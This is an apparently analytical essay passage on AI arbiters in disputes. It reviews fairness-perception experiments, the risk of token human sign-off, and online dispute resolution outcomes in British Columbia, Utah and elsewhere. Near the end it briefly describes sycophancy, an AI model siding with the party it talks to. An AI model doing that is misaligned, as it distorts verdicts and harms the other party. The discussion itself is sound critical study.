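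The frustration effect appears much less often than the ordinary benefit of voice, so an employer could not count on workers to recognize a sham hearing. But the effect does suggest that evidence of a pattern could expose one. A warehouse worker whose overtime claim fails after a polite hearing may blame bad luck. If a union then shows that the same system rejected 296 of the last 300 overtime claims, many of them supported by good timesheets, the worker may come to see the politeness as insulting.

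People who mistake a hollow hearing for a fair one can suffer a less visible harm, the loss of some self-respect. Brockner, Heuer and colleagues found in *High Procedural Fairness Heightens the Effect of Outcome Favorability on Self-Evaluations* that the fairer a procedure seems, the more its result affects what employees think of themselves. Workers who lose after a patient and apparently neutral hearing are more likely to conclude that they deserved it than those who can blame an obvious bully, even if the verdict was wrong.

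### How far acceptance is evidence of justice

Suppose two firms each discipline 100 workers in a year. Managers at the first are curt but careful. They punish five people wrongly, and 30 of the 100 appeal. The second firm's managers, who are charming but careless, punish 20 people wrongly, and ten appeal. A head of HR who judged the procedures by their appeal rates would choose the second, even though it wrongly punishes four times as many people.

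In another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments, advocates for the two sides gave the decision-maker a more biased selection of the available facts than a neutral investigator did. The procedure that most students considered fairest was therefore worse at establishing the facts, at least in that test.

Acceptance is better evidence that a verdict is just when people are well placed to notice an injustice and free to object to it. The companies in the federal arbitration study had lawyers, knew their own cases and could go to trial. A company that accepted an award probably found it tolerable, though it may also have wanted to avoid the expense of a trial. A worker who has never seen the rest of the evidence, can't afford a lawyer and needs a reference from the employer may accept almost any verdict.

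An investigator can learn more from a party's refusal to accept a verdict than from acceptance. A losing party may complain out of stubbornness, but a complaint that nobody would look at the full message thread is specific enough to check. If many workers make the same complaint about the same system, somebody should look for the missing evidence before dismissing them as sore losers.

Acceptance has some value even when it proves nothing about accuracy. Two colleagues who both accept a decision can go back to sharing an office, and a builder and a tiler can work together again. People also have good reason to want courtesy and a chance to speak, even when these don't change the verdict. But an AI arbiter's verdicts still need to be checked, even when people are highly satisfied with it.

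MacCoun suggests comparing what people believe about a procedure with how it actually produces its results. An employer could do this by recording the sanction the manager or the AI proposes before and after each hearing. If 400 workers in a row explain themselves and no explanation changes the proposed sanction, the hearings are probably for show, even if most of the workers say they felt heard.

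## Do people accept a hearing run by AI?

In 2018, 56 per cent of Americans told the Pew Research Center that it was unacceptable to use automated risk scores in parole decisions, according to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes. A poll like this doesn't show whether people object to the machine itself or to the bad decisions they expect from it. To separate these objections, researchers give readers the same story about a dispute, with the same verdict, but tell some that a human judge decided it and others that an algorithm did. The difference between the two groups' fairness ratings, called the human-AI fairness gap, measures only perceived legitimacy.

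### A camera, a bail request and a prison sentence

Chen and colleagues published two large experiments of this kind in 2022. For the first, in September 2020, they recruited 1,710 people to match the American population by age, gender, race and politics. Each person read one story about a man named John Smith, who loses in every version.

In one version, John pays $2,500 for a camera and believes the lens has a smudge. The retailer refuses a refund, and its terms of sale require arbitration. In another, police find four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he has to stay in jail until his trial. In the third, he waves a gun during a bank robbery, the teller dies of a heart attack, and he gets the maximum of fifteen years for manslaughter.

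The researchers randomly varied three details. Either a human or an algorithm, both described as highly competent, decided the case. John either had a hearing or didn't. At a hearing before the algorithm, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm could also assess his credibility and emotions. The reasoning was either a flowchart that anyone could rerun with different facts or too complex to describe in simple terms.

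Readers rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and the AI scored 0.47 points lower than the human on average. The gap was wider for the prison sentence (0.56) than for the refund (0.35), but this difference could easily be due to chance. In March 2021 the researchers repeated the experiment with 5,086 people, using only the bail story, and found a gap of 0.58.

This gap is consistent but modest. People in the larger experiment had just read that the AI kept a man in jail, and they still rated it about 4.2 on average, slightly on the fair side of the midpoint. Ratings also varied widely, and who decided and whether John had a hearing together explain only about 3 per cent of that variation.

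The type of case affected scores more than whether the judge was a human or an AI. An AI that imposed the fifteen-year sentence scored 4.4, while a human arbitrator who refused the camera refund scored 3.6. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration. Readers may also have believed John about the smudge, whereas in the criminal case he had pleaded guilty to manslaughter. If distrust of arbitration is the reason, a retailer that replaced its AI arbitrator with a human but still forced every customer into arbitration might gain less trust than it hoped.

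### How far a hearing helps

The average ratings in the bail experiment show what a hearing was worth to each kind of judge.

| Who decided on bail | No hearing | Hearing |
|---|---|---|
| Human judge | 4.59 | 4.95 |
| AI judge | 4.08 | 4.30 |

When an AI judge held a hearing, the gap between it and a human judge who held none shrank by a little under half. Giving reasoning that a party to the case could follow helped by a similar amount. An AI that offered both did about as well as a human who offered neither, an effect Chen and colleagues call "algorithmic offsetting".

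This could matter a lot to someone whose alternative is a manager who decides from a file and explains nothing. It would matter less to someone who could have a patient human judge, because the human judge still scored 0.65 points higher than the AI when both held a hearing.

The researchers found no statistically reliable evidence that a hearing helps an AI less than it helps a human, but the question remains fairly open. In the bail experiment, a hearing raised the AI's rating by 0.23 and the human's by 0.36. In the earlier experiment, the increases were 0.13 and 0.47. Neither difference is statistically significant on its own, but the AI gained less in both experiments. About a fifth of participants misremembered whether John had a hearing, so the true effect of a hearing may be larger for both judges.

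Written reasons may help an AI more. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, gave 4,250 people in Germany three stories about public decisions: an asylum seeker wants to move nearer to his sister, a mother wants a bilingual daycare place, and a graduate applies for a master's course. Some participants saw only the result. Others read that the decision followed the "applicable regulations", or read the general criteria. The most informative versions applied the criteria to the person's own case, or explained what would have needed to be different to change the decision.

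Giving reasons about the individual case raised fairness ratings for both human and automated decision-makers, but more for automated ones, which narrowed the gap between them and in some cases effectively closed it.

A language model can write individual reasons for every case at almost no cost, so giving reasons is an easy way for an employer to win trust. It is also easy to abuse because an explanation can be soothing but false, as Chen and colleagues warned in 2022. A worker might read that the system "gave careful weight" to their apology and have no way to find out whether the apology affected the decision.

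### Why the machine scores lower

Chen and colleagues used four more questions in the bail experiment to test whether people rate an AI judge as less fair because they think a machine cannot really listen. They asked participants how often the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it understood John's perspective, and whether John felt he had a good chance to make his arguments. They then estimated how much of the fairness gap each belief could account for.

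Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29 per cent of the gap and beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent. Understanding John's perspective accounted for 12 per cent, and voice for only 2 per cent. If these estimates are right, the gap could shrink as AI judges become more reliable and people learn of the improvement.

I would not rely too heavily on these percentages, because the researchers could randomly assign a judge to each reader but not a belief about that judge. Someone who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might give it a low accuracy rating for that reason. The story had told readers that the algorithm was very accurate, so those who rated it as less accurate were either doubting the story or expressing a more general unease.

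A hiring experiment also gives reason to doubt that people would accept a hearing run by AI. Wang and colleagues set each system's stated error rate independently of who made the decision, and job seekers still strongly preferred systems that included a human.

| Change to the hiring system | Increase in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| Cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10% | 29 points |
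| A human decides, with AI help | 27 points |
| Human review after a rejection | 16 points |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 13 points |
| A meaningful explanation | 13 points |
| Independent bias audit | 7 points |

Job seekers valued adding a human about as much as preventing two-thirds of the wrongful rejections. Some may have disbelieved the stated error rates, or worried about kinds of mistakes the rates didn't cover. But if they accepted the rates as correct and complete, they wanted a human for reasons other than accuracy. An employer that replaced its managers with a more accurate AI could therefore make better decisions and still lose people's trust.

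### When a human signs the decision

Most AI arbiters in use or on offer leave the final decision to a human. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, tested how this affects people's opinions in two experiments with 7,651 participants. The cases again concerned sentencing, bail and arbitration. The decision-maker was a human alone, an algorithm alone, or a human who considered an algorithm's recommendation before making the final decision.

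Having a human review the AI's recommendation eliminated the fairness gap, even when the review was brief, according to the University of Hong Kong's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2026), the announcement of a seminar on the study. Some participants read about a thorough review and others about a brief one.

The researchers therefore warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human sign-off makes a flawed automated process look legitimate. For example, two employers might use the same AI to propose 200 disciplinary warnings a year. A manager at the first spends 40 minutes on each file, or about 133 hours a year, while a manager at the second clicks "approve" after 30 seconds, or less than two hours a year. If workers consider both procedures equally fair, the second employer gets the same trust with about one-eightieth of the review time. Even the careful manager might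 not catch the AI's mistakes.

Each participant in the court experiments saw only one procedure, so those shown a brief review could not compare it with a thorough one. People might object to a 30-second check if they saw it next to a 40-minute one. But a real worker also sees only one procedure, and often sees much less of it than the participants did. Similarly, the American Arbitration Association's users never see the AI's draft.

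The job seekers in Wang and colleagues' experiment were similarly undemanding. They had only a 3-percentage-point preference for a system in which the AI makes suggestions and a human decides on every applicant, over one in which the AI first rejects some applicants and a human chooses among the rest. In the second system, no human looks at the applicants the AI has rejected unless there is a separate right of review.

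In the court experiments, human review fully closed the gap in perceived fairness among White participants and among conservatives, but only partly among Black liberals. According to the Hong Kong announcement, Black participants also rated the combined human-AI courts as less fair than White participants did. An earlier seminar announcement from the Dutch law journal NJB, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, reports that Black participants saw less difference between human and robot courts to begin with.

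One possible explanation is that people who expect human judges to treat them badly are less reassured by having one. Another American study, which *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* attributes to Kim and Peng (2024), fits this explanation. It found that people generally preferred human judges, but that racial and ethnic minorities approved of AI judges more than the majority did.

Two other studies suggest that a quick human signature on a machine's decision won't satisfy people in every setting. *Fair governance with humans and machines*, by Hermstrüwer and Langenbach, covered predictive policing, school admissions and the placement of refugees. Participants rated machine predictions with a lot of human involvement as the fairest, and decisions by machine alone as the least fair. In those settings, people seemed to care how much work the human did.

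In *Procedural Justice and The Limits Of Explanations In Human-AI Decision-Making* (Merz, Shollo and Hopf, 2026), 224 participants judged ethically sensitive decisions and rated a human and an AI together as less fair than either alone. The main reason seemed to be that the combination came across as less benevolent. The researchers coined the term "Hybrid Dysphoria" for people's discomfort when it is unclear which role the human plays and which the machine plays. Their sample was small compared with the 7,651 people in the court experiments, so I would give more weight to the court results. But courtrooms may be a special case, since people already know what a judge's signature is supposed to mean, while a letter from "HR, supported by AI" is much vaguer.

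### Decisions about people's own jobs

Research on AI in personnel decisions began with software much simpler than today's. Newman, Fast and Harmon argued in 2020 that employees can find an automated decision unfair even when it removes human bias, because they believe the software ignores their circumstances. This was a reasonable complaint about many such tools, which might record that a warehouse worker packed too few boxes but not that a conveyor belt had broken down. The objection is weaker now if the employer lets the worker submit an explanation, because a language model can read it.

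Workers may still feel the same way about newer systems. HRD's *AI-driven HR decisions make employees feel dehumanised, study finds* describes three online experiments, led by Choi Sungwoo of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, with nearly 700 people. Participants responded to promotion decisions and performance reviews by an AI or a human manager. When the AI decided, they felt less committed to the employer and more inclined to leave and to retaliate. Human Resources Online reports that the researchers attributed this to "organisational dehumanisation", the feeling that an employer treats someone as a functional unit rather than a person.

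Chao and Choi (2026) found almost the opposite in six experiments with more than 2,500 people, including business students in Asia and working adults in the United States and elsewhere. (This is Jungmin Choi, a different researcher.) Participants imagined a dispute at work. In some versions a colleague took credit for their work, and in others they caused an accident, with a bonus or promotion at stake. A manager or an AI then decided for or against them.

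People who won thought the decision was fair whoever had made it, but people who lost thought it was fairer if it came from the AI. Those who lost were also more willing to accept the AI's decision and to keep working productively after it. The researchers think this is because people see an AI as unemotional and therefore impartial.

These results might conflict partly because the situations differ. In a dispute over who did the work, a worker who suspects that the manager has a favourite may prefer an AI, since it has no personal ties to anyone in the office. The same worker may prefer a human in a performance review, to get credit for things that only a colleague would notice, such as calming an angry client.

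An experiment by Yunshil Cha supports the idea that distrust of the manager matters. Cha asked 120 people to imagine that a supervisor or an AI would evaluate them (University of New Hampshire, 2025). Some learned that the supervisor had recommended them for promotion over their teammates, and others that the supervisor had recommended the teammates. All participants rated on a 7-point scale how trustworthy each evaluation would be.

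| What the supervisor had done before | Trust in the supervisor | Trust in the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended the employee | 5.08 | 4.43 |
| Recommended the teammates | 2.71 | 4.66 |

Trust in the AI hardly changed, while trust in the supervisor fell by almost half. The participants who preferred the AI mainly wanted to avoid someone they expected to be against them, and did not think especially highly of the AI itself.

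Workers in many disciplinary cases have this reason for suspicion. If the manager who received the three hostile messages also runs the hearing, the worker who wrote them may be glad to have an AI decide instead. But the employer still chooses which messages the AI reads, and relief at avoiding the manager could make the worker less likely to ask about the rest of the thread.

Chao and Choi also found that when they reminded participants that algorithms often copy human biases, people who lost reacted the same way to the AI and the manager. Most of the AI's advantage therefore seems to have come from an unexamined assumption about AI.

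Employers may be tempted to leave that assumption alone and let the AI deliver bad news. A firm that turned down 300 requests for a bonus might receive fewer appeals if the letters named an AI as the decision-maker, even if the AI had made more mistakes than a manager would. Chao and Choi conclude that the main danger is that staff will passively accept AI decisions rather than rebel against them. They advise employers to tell staff about AI bias, provide explanations and human review, and track appeals and staff turnover. However, an employer that wanted fewer appeals would have little reason to tell staff about the bias.

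### When the decision is real

Most people in these experiments had nothing at stake. The readers of John Smith's story didn't lose $2,500 or spend a night in jail, and Chao and Choi's participants knew the promotion was imaginary. Wang and colleagues note that people subject to a decision react differently from onlookers. The job seekers in their study did choose systems for themselves, but only from descriptions on a screen.

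A few experiments came closer to real life. In one by Cameron Piercy and Rebecca Baumler, nearly 250 people completed an online job application and were then accepted or rejected (University of Kansas, *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows*). Their fairness ratings did not seem to depend on whether an algorithm, a hiring manager or a manager using an algorithm had made the decision. The fairness gap may be smaller for people who have received a decision themselves. But with only about 80 people for each kind of decision-maker, the experiment could easily have missed a gap of half a point.

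In Cui and Yasseri (2026), participants solved a short puzzle in teams of three, and a manager then gave one player a small bonus. Those who went without reacted more negatively if the manager was a female AI, even though the decision was the same. People apparently bring some of their prejudices about human bosses to AI ones. An employer could exploit this by giving its AI arbiter the name and voice that drew the fewest complaints.

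People's opinions of an AI system may also be a poor guide to whether they will put up with it. Wang and colleagues asked job seekers to rate, on a 5-point scale, the legitimacy of AI hiring and their willingness to apply to employers that use it. Legitimacy averaged 2.85 and willingness to apply 3.24. About 8 per cent doubted that AI hiring was legitimate but intended to apply anyway. A job seeker can try another firm, which is much harder for a worker facing a disciplinary hearing.

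The technology has also changed since some of the experiments. Chen and colleagues collected the data for their 2022 article before ChatGPT existed. Their imaginary AI turned John's speech into text and weighed it. A current system could ask him to photograph the lens against a white wall and then question him about the result, which might feel much more like a proper hearing. But people who use chatbots every day have also seen them make confident mistakes.

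Some researchers now study how people respond to language models that mediate live disputes rather than judge them. *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (2026) describes one such project with American participants. Its researchers caution that the models may take an overly Western perspective, which could lead to worse outcomes in disputes between people from different cultures. Chen and colleagues (2022) also avoided assuming that their American results would apply elsewhere.

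As of December 2026, there appears to be no published study of how real workers or claimants reacted after an AI arbiter ruled against them. Arbitration bodies could collect this evidence fairly easily. They could ask both sides to rate the procedure after presenting their arguments but before learning the result, so that winning or losing doesn't affect the ratings. They could then record who appeals. If some parties agreed to be randomly assigned a human or an AI arbiter, comparing the two groups would show whether the fairness gap persists when people have real money or a job at stake.

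## What online dispute resolution has delivered

Online dispute resolution (ODR) is the closest thing to a real test of cheap, remote justice, because people use it for disputes over their own money. In courts and tribunals that use it, a human nearly always makes any final decision. Results range from excellent to dismal, and much of the difference comes from how each system handles a party who never logs in.

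### British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal

The Canadian province of British Columbia runs a tribunal that works almost entirely online. It handles small claims of up to C$5,000, disputes in condominium buildings, some car-accident claims and a few other kinds of case. Small claims of that size generally have to go to the tribunal, because the ordinary court takes larger ones.

A claimant starts with the Solution Explorer, a free web tool that asks questions and gives legal information and template letters. If that doesn't settle the matter, the claimant files a claim and the other side must respond by a deadline. The two sides can negotiate online, and then a case manager tries to help them agree. If they can't, a tribunal member decides, usually from written evidence and arguments, occasionally after a video hearing. The province appoints the human members for up to five years, and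 a winner can enforce their decisions like court orders.

The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *2024/2025 Annual Report* (2025) gives the outcome of all 4,715 small claims that closed in the year to March 2025.

| How the small claim ended | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Settled or withdrawn | 2,196 | 47% |
| Final decision by a tribunal member | 1,081 | 23% |
| Default or non-compliance decision | 1,044 | 22% |
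| Tribunal refused to resolve it | 249 | 5% |
| Tribunal refused to accept it | 145 | 3% |

In a default decision, the tribunal rules without hearing from a respondent who never replied, and it generally assumes that they are liable. The same row includes a few non-compliance decisions, made against people who broke the tribunal's rules. So nearly as many claims ended because somebody didn't take part as were decided by a member on the evidence. This is a big improvement on 2018/19, when the default and non-compliance rate was 39 per cent, but it may not last. In one month of 2026, the rate was 35 per cent, or 190 of 548 small claims, according to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's monthly figures.

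The first row of the table is not a settlement rate, because claimants withdrew 232 small claims in the same month of 2026 and only 22 ended in a recorded agreement. Many people withdraw because the other side has paid, but others may have given up. The outcome is also unclear for most uses of the Solution Explorer. People used it 35,146 times in 2024/25, and only a quarter of those uses led to a claim. The tribunal takes this as a sign that many people solved the problem themselves, though some probably gave up.

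### Slow, and cheap only for the parties

The tribunal has become slower. Across all dispute types, the average dispute took 150 days in 2022/23 and 277 days in 2024/25, when small claims took 250. The tribunal blames rising demand and a tight budget. The backlog of small claims grew from 4,589 in March 2025 to 6,735 by the middle of 2026. A strike slowed the tribunal further, and the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *CRT Key Statistics October 2025* (2025) shows that it closed about 55 per cent fewer disputes than usual that month.

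Each closed dispute cost an average of C$2,109, a large sum relative to the C$5,000 limit on claims. Fees covered about 4 per cent of the tribunal's spending and taxpayers paid the rest. Even online, the tribunal needed staff, who accounted for most of the cost.

Only 18 of the tribunal's 112 staff and members decide cases, and the members' pay came to about C$3.2 million, or 22 per cent of total spending. Even if a free AI replaced all 18, the tribunal would still need nearly four-fifths of its budget for people who check applications, chase missing documents and help the two sides negotiate a settlement. An AI might do some of that work too, with less risk than in judging.

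### Who answers the survey

Of the people who answered the tribunal's 2024/25 survey, 80 per cent felt that it had treated them fairly and 75 per cent would recommend it, but only 51 per cent thought it had handled their dispute in a timely way. However, the tribunal sent about 11,000 invitations and received 487 replies, a response rate of 4 per cent. Of those who replied, 71 per cent had brought the claim and 20 per cent were responding to one. About 390 people therefore said the tribunal had treated them fairly, in a year with 1,097 default and non-compliance decisions across all types of dispute. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Participant Survey* (2026) for July 2026 had 36 responses.

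The tribunal invites people who lost by default to take its survey, but someone who never opened the claim is unlikely to respond. Many courts survey only those who finish the process.

Surveying only the people who finish an online process can greatly overstate satisfaction. In a made-up example, a court moves 1,000 debt cases online. Six hundred defendants never log in and lose by default. The other 400 finish the process, and 340 of them say it was fair, so the court reports 85 per cent satisfaction. If 60 of the 600 defaulters would also have called it fair, the true figure for all defendants is 400 in 1,000, or 40 per cent.

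Now suppose the court redesigns its login page badly and another 100 people give up, half of whom would have been dissatisfied. Of the 300 who still finish, 290 are satisfied. The court's satisfaction score rises from 85 to 97 per cent, even though the system has got worse, because the score leaves out people who gave up.

Appeal figures have the same weakness. In 2024/25 people asked the province's Supreme Court to review 33 of the tribunal's decisions, about two for every 100 final decisions the tribunal made that year. Losing parties who don't seek review may accept the result, or may see no point in going to a higher court over C$3,000. Requests to cancel default or non-compliance decisions are more telling. The tribunal ruled on 83 of these and granted 73, generally because the respondent had never received the notice of the claim.

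### Utah and the payday lenders

Utah launched its own system in September 2018 in West Valley City, a suburb of Salt Lake City. The Utah Supreme Court's *Standing Order No. 13* (2018) applied it to every small claim in the courts that joined the project. The state wanted to help people who couldn't take a day off work to go to court.

*Utah Small Claims Court Launches New Online Dispute Resolution Pilot Program* (Wilmet, 2018) describes the pilot's procedure. The claimant registers on the website within seven days of filing. The defendant has 14 days to register after receiving the papers, unless the court grants an exemption for undue hardship. A human facilitator then talks to both sides online, asks for evidence and writes up any settlement. If they don't settle, the case goes to an ordinary trial. If the defendant never registers, the claimant can ask for judgment for the full amount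 (Utah State Courts, *FAQs ODR*).

Samantha Thompson, a Utah resident, fell behind on a payday loan after her husband lost his job. The lender sued, and she looked for a hearing date in the court papers but found none. The instruction to register online was in the middle of the third page, followed by a case-sensitive web address of 55 characters. Four weeks later she learned that she had lost. She owed $671 for the loan and interest plus $324 in costs, and the court had ordered the lender to take the money from her wages. The lender had already filed 363 cases through the online system.

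Her story comes from The Markup's *Payday Lenders Are Big Winners in Utah's Chatroom Justice Program* (2022), which compared cases in West Valley City before and after the change. Defaults rose from about 43 to 59 per cent of cases. The rate rose from 46 to 62 per cent in cases brought by lenders and other businesses, but stayed at about one in five in cases brought by individuals. Five payday lenders filed 83 per cent of all cases.

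The comparison does not prove that the website caused the increase. The later period included the first ten months of the pandemic, and in Orem, the only other court with enough data, defaults fell from 51 to 46 per cent. American courts were also failing debtors long before they moved online. But there is direct evidence that the system kept people out. Butler, Mauet and colleagues tested it on volunteers who resembled typical borrowers (*The Utah Online Dispute Resolution Platform*, 2020). In a practice run, none of the four participants managed to type the web address into their phone, so the researchers had to shorten it before they could test anything else.

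Butler and colleagues also report that only 36 per cent of defendants logged in, and that half of the cases that both sides joined ended without a settlement or a voluntary dismissal. On those figures, about 18 of every 100 people sued resolved their case online. The researchers recommended a clearer summons, a shorter address and a scannable code. Utah took about a year and a half to make those changes.

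### What counted as success in Utah

The project aimed to lower default rates and, according to ADRIC, a Canadian institute for arbitrators and mediators, to even out the burden between people in court for the first time and repeat parties. Early praise for the system rested on other measures. Law360's *Utah's Online Dispute Platform Is Streamlining Small Claims* (2019) reported that claimants had served papers on defendants in 573 of 1,021 cases, or 56 per cent, and called this a marked improvement on an earlier response rate of about 15 per cent. The two rates are not comparable, because the 56 per cent measures how often defendants received the papers, not how often they responded.

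*NCSC's evaluation shows potential for Utah's ODR project* (National Center for State Courts, 2020) reported that most cases finished five weeks sooner on average, with fewer in-person hearings. Litigants often logged in outside court hours, which helps people who work shifts. The speed is harder to interpret because a default judgment can follow just 14 days without a response, so a rise in defaults can make a court look more efficient.

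Misti Brunelle, who owns the lender that sued Thompson, thinks the system helps borrowers. She told The Markup that very few people had ever turned up in person, and that she now agrees to payment plans of as little as $10 a month with those who log in. This may well be true, and Thompson said she would have liked such a plan. But the company's default rate rose from 49 to 65 per cent.

Supporters of AI arbiters hope to help people like a tiler who cannot afford to sue over $6,000. But according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Utah Is Using Data to Drive Debt Litigation Reform* (2022), individuals brought only 17 per cent of Utah's small claims in 2019. Making claims cheaper for the tiler also makes them cheaper for a lender with 400 borrowers in arrears, and the lender will learn the system much faster. A free AI judge would increase the lender's advantage unless someone also made sure that defendants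 knew about the cases against them.

### Other American courts

Utah was the only place The Markup examined where someone could lose a case by failing to register on the dispute resolution website. Elsewhere, the case goes back to the ordinary court, which is safer for defendants but often leaves the website almost unused.

*Online Dispute Resolution for Debt and Small Claims Cases* (Shestowsky and Shack, 2022) is an independent evaluation of a programme in Collin County, Texas. From September 2019 to August 2020, one court in the county told both parties to negotiate online before trial, with a human mediator available for $40 per party. The parties sent text messages when it suited them, and 72 per cent of the activity took place outside court hours.

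Claimants filed 2,148 cases, and defendants answered 698 of them. The court uploaded 341 of those to the system, partly because it had no email address for at least one side in many of the others. Both sides used the system in 81 cases. Of those, 73 per cent ended before trial, about the same share as among cases that didn't use it. The court had hoped to reduce defaults, but it told defendants about the system only after they had answered the claim, and most defaults happen before then.

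A $5 surcharge on civil cases across the county raised up to $137,590 for the software during the pilot, or about $1,700 for each case in which both sides used it. The per-case figure overstates the long-term cost because the county planned to extend the system to other courts. Shestowsky and Shack could not measure satisfaction because no one who had used the system answered their survey.

The Markup's *Can Chatrooms Replace Courtrooms?* (2022) collected figures from other courts.

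| Court system and type of case | Cases | Settled or resolved online |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Collins, Colorado (traffic) | 414 | 99% |
| San Joaquin County, California (traffic) | 6,287 | 90% |
| New Mexico (small claims) | 6,770 | 2.4% |
| Stanislaus County, California (small claims) | 700 | 0.3% |

Only 19 of about 80 courts replied to The Markup, and those with good results may have been more willing to reply, but the gap between traffic cases and small claims is still large enough to matter. In a small claim, someone must first find the other person and persuade them to log in, whereas a driver with a parking ticket already knows about it and has no private opponent. Michigan's programme manager estimated that 65 per cent of eligible cases never started because the second party didn't register, and some claimants had made up an email address for the person they were suing. When both sides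 did register, 54 per cent of cases settled, which implies about 19 settlements for every 100 eligible cases.

### Why eBay can enforce its decisions

Courts borrowed online dispute resolution from online marketplaces, where it works much better. The National Center for State Courts says that online retailers settle more than 60 million disputes a year this way, 90 per cent of them without a mediator or judge. These figures don't distinguish buyers who got their money back from buyers who gave up.

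On eBay, a buyer whose parcel never arrives can report it on the site, and the seller then has a few days to send a replacement or a refund. If the two can't agree, the buyer can ask eBay to decide, and the losing side can appeal to eBay. Sellers must accept this process to trade there, but buyers can go to their card company instead. eBay doesn't appear to publish how often sellers fail to respond, who wins or how many appeals succeed.

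Colin Rule, who ran dispute resolution at eBay and PayPal, reported in 2012 that buyers generally traded more after their first dispute than before it, even if they had lost. The exception was buyers whose cases took more than six weeks. The research came from the companies, and losing $20 may matter less to a buyer than a warning does to a worker. Still, the buyers' behavior suggests that long delays can reduce acceptance of the process more than losing does, which is a concern for a tribunal whose cases take 250 days.

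eBay's biggest advantage comes after the decision. It can refund the buyer at once and recover the money from the seller, and a seller who refuses to cooperate can lose the right to trade. It often has good evidence as well, such as the courier's tracking record. A tribunal can only issue an order. If a decorator ignores an order to repay C$900, the customer has to start a separate process to find the decorator's wages or bank account, and participants in British Columbia complain about exactly this. A payday lender with hundreds of judgments does it routinely.

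### The European Union's platform

In 2016 the European Commission opened a free website, available in every official EU language, for complaints about online purchases anywhere in the European Union. The website passed each complaint to the trader but did not decide the dispute. The two sides then had 30 days to agree on an approved body, such as an ombudsman or a mediation service, to handle it. If they didn't agree, the website closed the complaint.

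Online traders had to link to the platform, but most didn't have to take part. In its early years, more than four-fifths of complaints expired after 30 days, and about 2 per cent reached a dispute body. When the Commission proposed closing the platform in 2023, it counted two to three million visits a year, but dispute bodies handled only about 200 cases a year. Some shoppers got a refund directly from the trader after complaining, so the platform helped more people than the case count suggests. The Commission concluded that such low use didn't justify the cost of running the site or the duties it placed on traders. The platform stopped taking complaints in March 2025 and closed on 20 July.

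Utah and the European Union treated a failure to respond in opposite ways. A borrower in Utah who missed the notice lost the case, while a European trader who ignored a complaint usually lost nothing. Both rules tended to favour businesses. A better judge would not have changed either result, because most of these disputes never reached a judge.

### Has any court handed small claims to an AI?

In March 2019 Wired reported that Estonia's Ministry of Justice wanted a "robot judge" to decide claims of up to €7,000. Other publications repeated the story for years, often as though the judge already existed. In February 2022 the ministry published a denial, saying that Estonia was not developing an AI to replace judges, in small claims or any other cases, and that the public sector had never had such a project. The ministry was instead looking for ways to automate procedural steps.

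As of December 2026, no court or public tribunal appears to let an AI make the final ruling in a contested small claim. Private bodies have gone further, but even the American Arbitration Association's system has a human sign the decision. Singapore's courts have worked with the legal AI company Harvey on tools that translate and summarise documents for people who represent themselves in the Small Claims Tribunals, where a human still decides.

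Simple automation of undisputed debts is much older. German courts have used computers for decades to issue payment orders without examining whether the debt is real. A debtor can stop the process by objecting within two weeks, and a judge then hears the case if either side pursues it. This works well for debts that nobody contests, but a debtor who never opens the letter faces the same danger as with Utah's website.

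### When the two sides must go on working together

Most ODR cases involve people who will never deal with each other again. Condominium disputes are the closest to workplace disputes in these figures, because the neighbours still have to share a building after the decision. British Columbia's tribunal closed 751 condominium disputes in 2024/25. Tribunal members decided 35 per cent of them, and the parties settled or withdrew 54 per cent. Only 4 per cent ended in a default or non-compliance decision, compared with 22 per cent of small claims.

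Workplace cases would probably have few defaults too, because the employer knows where to find the worker and both care about the result. Notice could still fail, because an employer that suspends a worker often blocks their email account. A login link sent there would be as useless as Utah's 55-character address.

The condominium disputes took 352 days on average, about 100 days longer than small claims. Two colleagues who share an office can't wait that long, so speed may matter more in a workplace than in a dispute with a distant shop. The choice of outcome also matters more, because colleagues may need an apology, a new shift pattern or a different manager rather than the refund that can settle a dispute between strangers. A facilitator is better placed than a judge to arrange any of these workplace remedies.

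An employer can enforce a decision much as eBay can, because it controls pay, shifts and access to the building. But the employer is often a party to the dispute, whereas eBay usually isn't. The employer can carry out a final warning immediately, but a worker who is found to be owed three months' overtime has to wait until the employer chooses to pay or a court forces it to.

Two 2024 court rulings on the tribunal's decisions bear on how any online judge should handle missing evidence. In the first, a condominium owner said that the president of the building's council had approved some alterations. Without an oral hearing, the tribunal found that nobody had approved them and ordered the owner to reverse the work. The British Columbia Supreme Court set the decision aside. It held that when people represent themselves, the tribunal must actively consider whether its procedure can establish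 the truth, and may need to hold an oral hearing even if nobody requests one. The court also held that the tribunal should have asked who made the alterations, since other evidence pointed to a previous owner.

In the second case, a homeowner refused to let a contractor's expert inspect a repaired ceiling, and the tribunal relied on the homeowner's expert. The same court upheld that decision. The contractor could have asked the tribunal to order an inspection but hadn't, and the court didn't want to burden a quick, informal procedure with a duty to order one unprompted.

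An AI arbiter could handle the case of the worker given a final warning over three hostile messages in either way. If its designers followed the approach in the first case, it would ask the employer for the rest of the thread. If they followed the second, it would wait for the worker to request the thread, and many workers wouldn't know they could.

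## How a one-sided record misleads an AI judge

Suppose an employer gives a worker a final warning for sending hostile messages to a colleague, and picks three of those messages to show an AI arbiter. If neither the worker nor the arbiter asks for the rest of the thread, the arbiter has to judge the warning from those three messages. It could interpret them correctly and still get the case wrong, because the colleague may have spent the morning mocking the worker's stammer in messages the employer left out.

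Missing evidence is easy to confuse with slant and sycophancy. In a slanted account, everything relevant is in the file, but a manager's covering note calls the messages "a campaign of abuse" and mentions the mockery in half a sentence. Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to side with the person it is talking to, which can distort a verdict even when both parties have given full accounts. If a developer eliminated both problems, the AI could still be wrong about the three messages because the file would still lack evidence.

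### What three hostile messages prove

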